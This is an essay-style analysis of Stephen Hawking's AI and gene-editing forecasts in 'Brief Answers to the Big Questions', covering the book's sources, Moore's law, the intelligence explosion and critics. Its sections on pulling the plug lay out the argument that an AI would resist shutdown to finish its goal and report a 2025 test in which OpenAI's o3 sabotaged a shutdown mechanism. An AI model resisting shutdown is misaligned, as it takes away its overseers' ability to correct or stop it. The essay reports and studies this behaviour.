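# Stephen Hawking's forecasts about AI and gene-edited humans in "Brief Answers to the Big Questions"

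## The book and the earlier texts it was made from

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* is the last popular book by the British physicist Stephen Hawking (1942–2018). It came out on 16 October 2018, seven months after his death. Each of its ten chapters addresses a question he was often asked, on subjects ranging from the existence of God to time travel. Hawking (2018) predicts that computers will probably overtake humans in intelligence within a hundred years, and says that the arrival of super-intelligent machines would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He also predicts that people will learn this century to edit their own intelligence and aggression.

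Hawking was a physicist, not a computer scientist or geneticist. He became known in the 1970s for showing that black holes radiate, held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge for thirty years, and gained a vast readership with *A Brief History of Time* (1988). The physicist Kip Thorne, an old friend who wrote the book's introduction, lists the AI question among four for which Hawking's answers "cannot possibly be rooted solidly in his science".

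Hawking's views on AI carried weight mostly because he was famous. His daughter Lucy writes in the afterword that people listened when he spoke, whether about the National Health Service or the expansion of the universe. But his statements on AI, and some of their wording, also came out of a circle that included leading AI researchers. He advised Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded in 2014 to work on large-scale risks from technology. Scientific American traced the public warnings of Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk to an initiative of Tegmark's.

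Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as understanding speech or making plans. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means that an AI system pursues what people want it to pursue. Hawking's phrase for this is "goals aligned with ours".

### How the book came together

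According to the publisher's note, the book draws on Hawking's enormous archive of answers to the big questions, in the form of speeches, interviews and essays. He was still developing the book when he died, and his academic colleagues, family and estate completed it. Lucy Hawking adds that it was his idea to bring his contemporary writings together in one volume, and that he worked on it in his last year but never saw the final version. The estate thanks two dozen people for helping to compile it, including Thorne and the astronomer Martin Rees. The AI chapter does not give dates for individual lines.

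Chapter 9 is about AI, with only a few sentences on gene editing, and chapter 10 restates the AI forecasts more briefly. The forecast of gene-edited "superhumans" is in chapter 3, which is about alien life and originated in a 1996 lecture. In 2022 the publisher reissued the AI and alien-life chapters together as a small paperback, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*

### Where chapter 9 came from

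Hawking had already made most of the argument about AI in public, some of it several times. The earliest source is an article from spring 2014, timed to the film *Transcendence*, which he signed with Tegmark, the physicist and Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. The Huffington Post ran the first version, which Wei quoted that April in *We should take Skynet seriously* and which a 2014 blog post, *Beware of Super Machines*, copied at length. The Independent published a slightly different version in May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*.

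In December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that AI might redesign itself and leave people behind. Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* quotes these remarks. The next month he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates to 11 January.

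The next text, a talk Hawking gave at Google's Zeitgeist conference near London in May 2015, matters most for chapter 9. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking AI speech*, wrote that he thought of it as "A Brief History of Intelligence". A full transcript survives on an anonymous blog as *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021). The blog alone would be weak evidence, but Tech Monitor's report on the talk quoted several of the main passages in nearly the same words.

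Three later texts supplied most of the rest. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, collected the answers Hawking gave to Reddit users in October 2015. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* contains his speech opening a new AI research centre in October 2016. In *让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园* (Hawking, 2017), the Chinese outlet Zhishifenzi printed the full English text of his video address to a technology conference in Beijing in April 2017.

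The table sets passages of chapter 9 beside their earliest match among these texts.

| Passage in chapter 9 | Earliest match | How the wording compares |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is "central to what it means to be human" | Cambridge speech, October 2016 (University of Cambridge) | Identical |
| Earthworm brains and computers; machines overtake people within a hundred years | Google talk, May 2015 | Reworded; chip capacity doubles every eighteen months instead of every two years |
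| Einstein was smarter than his parents; machines as far above us as we are above snails | Reddit answers, October 2015 (Tegmark) | Nearly identical, but "If this happens" has become "When" |
| "potentially our worst mistake ever" | Huffington Post, April 2014 (*Beware of Super Machines*) | Identical; The Independent had "worst mistake in history" |
| AI research as the building of "intelligent agents" | Open letter, January 2015 (Future of Life Institute) | Follows the Beijing paraphrase of the letter |
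| AI takes off on its own and people are "superseded" | BBC interview, December 2014 (Silicon UK) | Nearly identical, with "The concern is that" in front |
| AI may develop "a will of its own" | Cambridge speech, October 2016 (University of Cambridge) | Nearly identical |
| AI weapons as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" | Google talk, May 2015 | Identical |
| Short-term effects depend on who controls AI, long-term effects on whether anyone can | Huffington Post, April 2014 (Wei) | Identical |
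| A "text message" from approaching aliens | Huffington Post, April 2014 (Wei) | Nearly identical; The Independent had only "message" |
| The ants and the hydroelectric project | Reddit answers, October 2015 (Tegmark) | Identical |
| The open letter, the Cambridge centre, legal personhood for robots | Beijing speech, April 2017 (Hawking) | Shortened |
| The fire extinguisher; the race between technology and wisdom | Google talk, May 2015 | Nearly identical |

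Chapter 9 is mainly the Google talk, with long stretches of the Beijing speech and a few Reddit answers added. The joint article of 2014 came into the book through the talk, which is why the book matches the Huffington Post where the article's two versions differ. The Kalashnikov line is better known from an open letter on autonomous weapons of July 2015, but Hawking had used it two months earlier. The passages on mega-cities, same-day delivery, digital doubles, brain–computer interfaces and the gene-editing technique CRISPR have no counterpart in these speeches.

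Text from the open letter also reached the book indirectly, through Hawking's 2017 Beijing speech. The letter explained that AI had grown together with neighbouring fields because researchers adopted probabilistic and statistical methods. The speech replaced this, the only technical explanation in the passage, with "as a result of this recent work", and the book keeps that phrase. A few pages later, Hawking describes the open letter and names the institute that drafted it, but does not mention that he has already used part of its text.

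Four people signed the lines about the alien message and about who controls AI, and thousands signed the letter. The Independent's headline named only Hawking, whereas CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* listed Tegmark and Russell before him. It is not known who drafted what. Hawking later delivered much of this material under his own name, so the book is decent evidence that he stood by these views. It is weak evidence that he worked them out himself, and even weaker evidence that they were his conclusions at the end of his life.

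Some sentences in the book seem to come from news reports. Chapter 9 describes the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Hawking opened in 2016, in words that do not appear in his speech at the opening but closely match The Guardian's news report of it. In the chapter, the centre's purpose is "researching the future of intelligence as crucial to the future of our civilisation", where the "as" is ungrammatical. Hawking's speech called the centre's research crucial. A reporter might well write that he praised it *as* crucial, and the "as" in the book seems to be left over from such a sentence.

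The paragraph on robots has a similar flaw. Hawking describes a report to the European Parliament that considered whether advanced robots might be "electronic persons" in law, then cites Lorna Brazell of the law firm Osborne Clarke, who "says in the report" that we do not give whales and gorillas personhood. A parliamentary report is unlikely to include a private lawyer's remark. Brazell was probably speaking to a newspaper, perhaps The Guardian, which covered the proposal in January 2017, and "the report" was probably the newspaper's. Brazell is described as a partner at the firm in the Beijing text and as a consultant in the book, so someone seems to have checked the job title without correcting the source of the quotation.

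Both passages were already in Hawking's speech of April 2017, so the editors who worked on the book after his death did not write them. According to the estate's acknowledgements, he needed increasing help with communication in his later years. An assistant may have assembled parts of the speech from press cuttings.

### What the editing changed

The largest substantive change concerns jobs. In 2014 the four co-authors, citing the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, thought AI might bring "both great wealth and great dislocation". In the book, Hawking writes that AI may automate our jobs "to bring both great prosperity and equality". That phrase is also in the transcript of the Google talk, so the book's editors did not introduce it.

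But it was inconsistent with nearly everything else Hawking said on the subject. Five months after the talk, he told Reddit users that technology seemed to be "driving ever-increasing inequality". In a Guardian column in late 2016, summarised in the World Economic Forum's *This will be the impact of automation and AI on jobs* (2016), he warned that AI would extend job losses deep into the middle classes. In Beijing he spoke of machines that could "swiftly destroy millions of jobs". The Beijing version of the passage on superseded humans included the sentence "It will bring great disruption to our economy". The book reproduces the sentences on either side but omits this one. Readers who know only the book will get nearly the opposite of what Hawking was telling audiences in 2016 and 2017.

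Splicing two sources together caused another change. In the Google talk, Hawking forecast that computers would overtake people within a hundred years. He went straight on to alignment, saying that "when that happens" people would have to make sure that the machines' goals matched their own. The editors put the Reddit sentence about snails between these two statements, so "when that happens" now refers to an intelligence explosion, meaning a very fast rise in machine intelligence as AI systems design better ones. Read literally, the passage delays work on alignment until machines are as far above us as we are above snails. Hawking cannot have meant this, since he argues for planning ahead in the same chapter, so the change looks like an editing accident.

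The chapters also differ in mood. In chapter 9 Hawking describes the view that people can keep command of technology for quite a long time, and replies that, although he is well known as an optimist, "I am not so sure". In chapter 10 he believes, "as an optimist", that people can build AI that benefits the world and works in harmony with them. The Beijing speech contained both the doubt and the assurance that he was "at heart an optimist", and chapter 9 kept only the doubt, so the difference should not be read as a change of mind. Chapter 10 seems to contain somewhat later material. Its line that AI might infinitely help us, ignore us or destroy us comes from the Beijing speech, but Hawking repeated it in Lisbon in November 2017, four months before his death, according to a CNBC report quoted in MacDailyNews' *A.I. could be worst event in the history of our civilization* (2017).

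Other signs that the book was assembled from separate texts are easy to find. Chapter 9 defines intelligence near its start as the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, and near its end as the ability to adapt to change. Chapters 9 and 10 contain almost the same sentence about young people and science. Chapter 10 opens with a tribute to Einstein from an earlier speech, which the official Hawking website lists as Hawking's *Ted Talk* (2008). That date must be wrong, because the speech mentions gravitational waves, which detectors first registered in September 2015.

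Chapter 7 gives a second view on timing, which is harder to reconcile with the rest of the book. Hawking expects "not much" of the coming growth in biological and electronic complexity to happen within the next hundred years. He adds that the doubling of computer power has already begun to slow, and he allows a thousand years for the redesign of human DNA.

### How reviewers took it

Most of the book's wording on AI was already between one and four years old, so on that subject it was misleading for the press to present the book as a parting message. The Associated Press headlined its story "In Posthumous Message, Hawking Says Science Under Threat", and Quartz said he had "left us bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens".

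Reviewers liked the book. Matin Durrani of *Physics World* called it Hawking's manifesto, "optimistic, upbeat and visionary". John Horgan was more sceptical in *The Wall Street Journal*, though about string theory and the multiverse. Critics differed on what the book says about AI. Marcelo Gleiser, a physicist writing for NPR, found a belief that people would develop a positive relation with intelligent machines, which fits chapter 10. Abigail Higgins of Vox picked out the warning that AI is likely to outsmart us, which fits chapter 9, but she also found a deeper faith in human wisdom.

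Tim Radford told readers of *The Guardian* that the text came from about half a million words of essays, lectures and keynote speeches, but he judged the result "up to the minute". Chapter 10 still includes Google Now and Cortana, two digital assistants carried over from the 2014 article, among the recent landmarks of AI.

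## The forecast that computers will overtake human intelligence

Hawking spreads his reasons for this forecast over a few paragraphs of chapter 9. He does not number them, but they form an argument in six steps:

1. An earthworm's brain works in much the same way as a computer.
2. Human brains evolved from simpler ones, so they do not differ in kind from a worm's.
3. Computers can therefore, in principle, match human intelligence or exceed it.
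4. No physical law forbids arrangements of matter that compute better than brains do.
5. If Moore's law continues, so that computers double in speed and memory every eighteen months, they will probably overtake people within a hundred years.
6. Once AI is better than people at designing AI, it can improve itself without their help, and an intelligence explosion may follow.

Hawking argues fairly well that such machines are possible. His argument for the date is much weaker.

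### From earthworms to people

Gradual evolution does not rule out a difference in kind. Water cools gradually and then freezes, and an unbroken line of ancestors links animals that could not speak to people who can. But Hawking needs only the weaker claim that a big enough computer can simulate a human brain, whatever new abilities appeared during evolution. This follows if a computer can simulate a single nerve cell and the brain is a very large number of such cells in a more elaborate arrangement.

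Hawking put the point better in Beijing in 2017. According to the South China Morning Post's *Stephen Hawking's question to China* (2017), he saw "no real difference" between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can. This version compares results, which a computer could match while working quite differently from a brain, much as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings.

Hawking supports the step from matching human intelligence to exceeding it by pointing out that Einstein was smarter than his parents. He first made the point in reply to a Reddit user who had wondered whether a creature could be more intelligent than its creator. The analogy is loose because parents do not design their children. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is a better example, since in May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which none of its programmers could have done.

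Hawking's claim that no physical law prevents computers from surpassing human intelligence is hard to dispute. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts, and computers have neither limit. But the claim is not evidence that anyone knows how to build such a computer.

### Penrose's objection

The Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose, an old collaborator of Hawking's, was the best-known scientific opponent of this argument. He accepts that the mind depends on a physical brain, but denies that a computer could simulate everything the brain does. Penrose (1990), summarising his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, argued that the laws of physics allow processes that no computer can properly simulate, and that these probably occur where present theory has an important gap.

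Penrose's main evidence comes from the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can still see that such a statement is true. If so, they are not simply following a set of rules that they could know to be sound, and their understanding is not computation. Since nearly all known physics is computable, he looks for a non-computable process in the collapse of the quantum wave function, the step in which a spread of possibilities becomes a single outcome. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this collapse happens in microtubules, tiny structures inside nerve cells.

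Penrose made the case again in *The Large, the Small and the Human Mind* (1997), which includes replies by Hawking and two other critics. Johnson, who reviewed the book, took its main point to be that the brain's physical action "cannot even be simulated computationally".

Hawking's reply, "Objections of an unashamed reductionist", used the earthworm example eighteen years before he repeated it at Google. He preferred to discuss intelligence because people can measure it from outside, which they cannot do with consciousness. Penrose had conceded that no sharp line divides human from animal intelligence, so Hawking thought it enough to consider a worm. He had no doubt that a computer could simulate a worm's brain, and he saw no obstacle in Gödel's theorem because worms do not reason about mathematics. He argued that natural selection then turned such brains into human ones by favouring survival,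 not mathematical ability. People can use the resulting intelligence to prove theorems, but they do it by hit and miss, without any procedure they know to be sound.

That last point is the strongest, because Penrose's argument applies only to a reasoner whose methods are reliable. Other critics also questioned his assumptions about reliability. The physicist Brian Josephson, in *On being 'dead-alive'* (Times Higher Education, 1997), wrote that Penrose had disproved only one model of the mind, a program that answers every mathematical question correctly. The argument does not apply to a network of neurons that learns mathematics by training and sometimes makes mistakes. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), examined a second version of the argument, which he found more interesting. He traced its contradiction to the assumption that people can know their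 own reasoning is sound, which causes problems whether or not the mind is a computer.

Hawking's worm example supports his case less than he supposed. If there is no sharp line between worms and people, someone already convinced that human thought is not computable can conclude that the worm's brain is not computable either. Penrose leans that way, since he expects some consciousness in other animals with the same structures in their brains. The dispute depends on whether the physics inside a nerve cell is computable, which the worm example cannot settle. Penrose's answer requires a theory that does not yet exist, and Plotnitsky (1997) noted in *Penrose's Triangles* that Penrose himself admitted it was speculative.

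Penrose also used chess problems that an average player could solve but that defeated Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. In one type, a person sees at once that a wall of pawns will hold, while the machine calculates moves without detecting this. Josephson replied that nobody had yet made the effort to program that kind of insight.

Penrose had not changed his mind by May 2018, two months after Hawking's death, when he debated the philosopher Emanuele Severino in Milan. The talks were published in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence* (Penrose, Severino and colleagues, 2022). Its editor, Fabio Scardigli, explains that Penrose thinks computers lack real understanding and so pose no danger of taking over the world, while Hawking held the opposite view. Penrose did allow that people might build a conscious device from the right physical components. He could therefore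 accept Hawking's claim about arrangements of matter and still deny that an ordinary computer would be one of them.

The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 make the argument from Gödel much less relevant to Hawking's forecast. If deep mathematics required an insight that no computer can have, these systems should have failed. The proofs do not refute the argument, however, because a computer-checked proof stays within a formal system.

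### A century of Moore's law

Moore's law is an observation about the chip industry, not a law of nature. At one doubling every eighteen months, a century contains about 67 doublings:

100 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67, and 2^67 ≈ 10^20

A computer that much faster would finish in one second a task that would take a computer of 2018 about three trillion years.

Ordinary chips cannot improve that much without using vastly more power. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A good processor in 2018 used at most about ten billion (10^10) times that minimum for each arithmetic operation, so chips could achieve perhaps half of the 67 doublings at the same power.

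A more serious problem is that Moore's law is about hardware. A faster computer runs the same program sooner, but it does not supply a program that can reason. For example, the nematode *C. elegans*, a much simpler worm than Hawking's, has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Any laptop of 2018 was fast enough to run a simple model of 302 cells, but nobody had reproduced the animal's full behaviour, because biologists did not know enough about how the cells worked.

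Hawking also never estimates how much computing power human intelligence requires. Without that number, no one can work out a date from a growth rate. The history of the passage suggests he did not calculate the date. In the Google talk, he used a doubling time of two years for chips, which gives 50 doublings in a century, or a factor of about 10^15. The change to eighteen months made the computers at the end of the century about 100,000 times more powerful, but the forecast remained a hundred years.

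AI has advanced much faster than chips for two main reasons, the first of which is spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Moore's law, as Hawking states it, gives growth of 1.6 times a year. Over ten years, that would be a hundredfold increase, compared with at least a millionfold at the rate Epoch AI estimated. Developers made up the difference mostly by buying more chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016.

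The other reason is better algorithms, the methods by which a model learns. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. They also found that growth in computing had contributed more than better algorithms. Together, the two trends multiply to more than a tenfold gain each year. At that pace, a gain of 10^20 would take less than twenty years, although spending cannot keep growing so fast for that long.

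Hawking gives part of this explanation himself. A page after the passage on Moore's law, he describes a "virtuous cycle" in which small improvements in AI are worth large sums of money and so attract more investment, but he does not connect it to the date he forecasts. He also expects quantum computers to transform AI with "exponentially faster speeds", but the advances since 2018 came from conventional chips.

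### The hundred-year date

Hawking was surer of the date in his May 2015 Google talk than in the book. Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) and CIO's *Zeitgesit 2015* (2015) quoted him as saying that computers "will overtake humans with AI". In the book, he wrote only that they are "likely to" do so if Moore's law holds.

Hawking was more careful that October. A Reddit user with a degree in AI asked whether he was warning about current systems or about a distant future. He said the distant future and added that AI researchers had no consensus on the timing. In the answers that Tegmark collected, Hawking tells readers not to trust anyone who claims to know for sure that human-level AI will, or will not, arrive in their lifetime. This does not strictly contradict a forecast of "likely" within a century, but it is a better guide to how much anyone knew.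 The book leaves this warning out, though it does mention that, according to the European Parliament report on robots, AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades.

AI researchers at the time disagreed widely. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers put a 50% chance on this happening within 45 years. But when the team asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the figure rose to 122 years. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 77-year difference came from the wording. Hawking's forecast of a century falls between the two answers.

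Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The date for an even chance of automation had moved to 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The second date is almost exactly at the end of Hawking's hundred years, but the first was more widely quoted by 2023.

### The intelligence explosion

Hawking credits the last step of his argument to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the name "technological singularity" for this in a 1993 essay.

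Hawking writes that Good "realised" this, as though it were a discovery, but Good called his article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000. Vinge made a much bolder forecast than Hawking's, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Chapter 9 contains two versions of this forecast. Hawking gave the older one to the BBC in 2014, and The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right* discussed it. In that version, AI advances on its own once people have developed it. The version from Reddit adds the condition that AI must first become better than people at AI design, so that it can improve itself without human help. The Reddit version is more useful because people can check whether AI has met this condition.

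A good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion is that research gets harder as a field advances. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that sustaining Moore's law had come to require more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each generation of machines may be smarter than the last but make slower progress, because the easy improvements have already been made.

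The answer is that chip research did not produce more chip researchers, whereas AI research might produce more AI researchers. A simple model shows what this changes. Let *R* be all the research done so far and *A* the quality of AI software, with *A* = *R*^*r*. The number *r* measures how well research pays off. If AI systems do the research, its speed is proportional to their quality:

d*R*/d*t* = *k* × *R*^*r*

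If *r* is greater than 1, doubling the research more than doubles the quality of the software, and progress keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is less than 1, AI keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate. So an explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the difficulty doesn't rise too quickly.

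Nobody has measured *r* precisely enough to settle the matter. The model also leaves out experiments. Researchers test new methods by training AI models, which takes chips, and a laboratory with a million AI researchers would have no more chips than before. Better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, but perhaps not by enough. Hawking's "may" is about right. His comparison with snails does not follow from the argument, which gives no reason to expect the process to get that far or to stop there.

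### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

Hawking asked readers to imagine technology "out-inventing human researchers". This has happened in parts of mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, followed in November. The same month, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

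People still contributed to some of this work. Michael Douglas, David Gross and colleagues, the experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof, said OpenAI had not properly credited the human research behind it. In other work, people contributed little. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their role was to check, simplify and clarify those ideas.

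Hawking's condition for an intelligence explosion was that AI could improve itself "without human help". AI is still a long way from that, but it is getting closer. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

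The rest has not happened yet. The "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, sharply shortened the group's estimates. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If they are right, computers will overtake people about ninety years before Hawking's deadline.

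## The claim that superintelligence would be the best or the worst event

Hawking expects superintelligence to turn out either extremely well or extremely badly. He hopes AI could end disease and poverty and help repair the damage industry has done to nature. He also gives two different reasons to fear it but does not distinguish between them.

### The anthill and the "will of its own"

Hawking illustrates the danger with a story about ants. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project has nothing against ants but floods an area with an anthill in it, because the ants have no place in the plan. Hawking concludes that people should fear an AI's competence, not its malice. A superintelligence will pursue its goals very effectively, and people will suffer if those goals leave out something they need. Tegmark gave Scientific American a milder example, in which a super-intelligent car told to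 reach the airport as fast as possible would deliver its passenger "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit".

Hawking gives the other reason a few paragraphs earlier, where he writes that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. He does not explain how. The phrase suggests a machine that develops goals nobody gave it, such as gaining power or freedom. The AI in the dam example does what its makers asked, and the harm comes from what they forgot to ask for. Better goals would prevent that harm, but they would not help against a machine that abandons the goals it was given.

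Hawking was clearer about this on Reddit in October 2015. A biologist objected that living things compete because evolution selected them for reproduction, and that an AI need not have such an urge. In the answers that Tegmark collected, Hawking agreed that people should not expect AI to have the goals of evolved creatures, and said that a designed AI "can in principle have any drives or goals". But he was still worried, citing the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that a very intelligent AI will probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, because both help it achieve whatever other goals it has.

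For almost any goal,

P(success if the machine stays on) > P(success if someone switches it off)

A machine that plans ahead and pursues only its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. This is true whether the goal is to cure cancer or to calculate digits of pi. The machine has a similar reason to acquire money and computer chips, which could help it achieve either goal.

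The argument fails if resisting shutdown would hinder the machine's goal more than help it, or if the goal includes obeying people who try to switch it off. It can also fail if the machine is unsure what its goal should be. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues showed that such a machine can do better by letting a person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence that the machine was about to make a mistake.

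Omohundro's argument connects Hawking's two fears, because a machine that fought its owners to finish its job would look as if it had a will of its own. But the book omits both this argument and the warning against expecting AI to have the goals of evolved creatures.

### Pulling the plug

Hawking ends Chapter 9 by asking whether people can always pull the plug on AI. He answers with a joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and it says, "There is now," and fuses the plug.

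Hawking does not credit the joke, which condenses "Answer", a very short 1954 story by the American writer Fredric Brown. Chace reprints the ending in *Favourite relevant SF short story*. A man throws a switch that draws power from ninety-six billion planets, and a colleague asks the new machine whether there is a God. It answers, "Yes, now there is a God." When the first man leaps for the switch, a bolt of lightning strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

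Hawking's joke doesn't explain why the machine would prevent people from switching it off. Russell, using the same reasoning as Omohundro, argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the machine will fail at its task if someone switches it off, so it will have taken steps in advance to prevent this. He compares relying on the off switch to trying to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares".

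Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested this in 2025. It gave AI models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind then reran the test with instructions that shutdown took priority over the task, and the resistance disappeared. The models may have been confused about which instruction took priority. Even so, o3 treated the off switch as an obstacle to its work without being given a goal of self-preservation, which is consistent with Omohundro's argument.

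### A forecast without a probability

Hawking never says how likely the best and worst outcomes are, so nobody can score his forecast in the usual way, and he could claim success with either outcome. The standard method, the Brier score, subtracts the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and squares the difference. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes a survey in which AI scientists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI at 8% on average. That estimate would score 0.08² = 0.0064 if there were no catastrophe, close to a perfect 0, and 0.92² ≈ 0.85 if there were one, close to the worst possible score of 1.

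Hawking's claim rules out a middling result, so it would be wrong if superintelligence turned out to be a mixed blessing, as the car was. The scientists in the survey thought such a result quite possible. They rated "on balance good", a milder category than "extremely good", as the most likely outcome, at 40%.

In chapter 10, Hawking weakens even this claim. Right after repeating "best or worst", he says that AI might help us infinitely, ignore and sideline us, or destroy us. People whom a superintelligence ignored might live much as before, which would be neither the best nor the worst thing ever to happen.

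The list of three outcomes was not originally Hawking's. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, from December 2014, quotes almost the same words from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. The reporter included Carpenter as a less gloomy voice, since he was betting that AI would be a positive force. In chapter 9, Hawking also cites Carpenter's view, without naming him, that people can command technology for "a decently long time", and says he is not so sure.

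The same BBC report contains Hawking's most famous remark on the subject, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". "Could" is a weak claim, since it would be true whether the chance was one in a million or nine in ten. His other versions are also less firm than the book's "would be either". In the 2014 joint article, AI was "potentially" the best or worst thing, and on Reddit it was "likely" to be one or the other. At a conference in Lisbon in November 2017, he added, "We just don't know", according to *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty* (Detrick, 2017).

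Hawking did not need a probability to argue for research. Let *G* be the value of the good outcome, *B* the value of the bad one, and *d* the amount by which research lowers the chance of the bad one. The research is then worth

*d* × (*G* − *B*)

whatever the chance was to begin with. If the two outcomes are as far apart as he thinks, even a tiny *d* is worth a great deal. But *d* has to be more than zero.

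### The critics and Russell's replies

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, thought that *d* was zero for now. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* (2015), he said he did not work on evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either problem might matter in hundreds of years, he said, but he did not know how to work on it productively. Fortune (2016) reported that he told a conference a year later that others were welcome to set up a committee on the subject, but "I don't want to be on it".

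Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought Ng's comparison was wrong, because the world was already spending heavily on more capable AI. He likened this to planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

This addresses how far off the danger is, but not Ng's complaint that he would not know where to begin. The complaint was reasonable in 2015 but soon became weaker. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred, and developers later used the method to make chatbots follow instructions.

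Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the question with a survey of AI experts. He counted every answer of "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, pointed out that a catastrophe more than 25 years away is still worth preventing.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the people giving the warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", as quoted in Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. In a 2017 interview, excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he named Hawking and Martin Rees among them. Hawking did not work in AI, but Russell, who signed the 2014 article with him, did. Russell also listed Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good among those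 who had raised concerns.

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", who received 27% of a public vote among ten nominees. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, named Hawking and Elon Musk, though he said that neither was personally a Luddite. He argued in ITIF (2016) that doomsday talk frightens policymakers and the public and so erodes support for AI research. Support does not seem to have eroded, since by 2020 Russell was speaking of hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Russell also thought the charge of Luddism absurd, because nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control a fission reaction.

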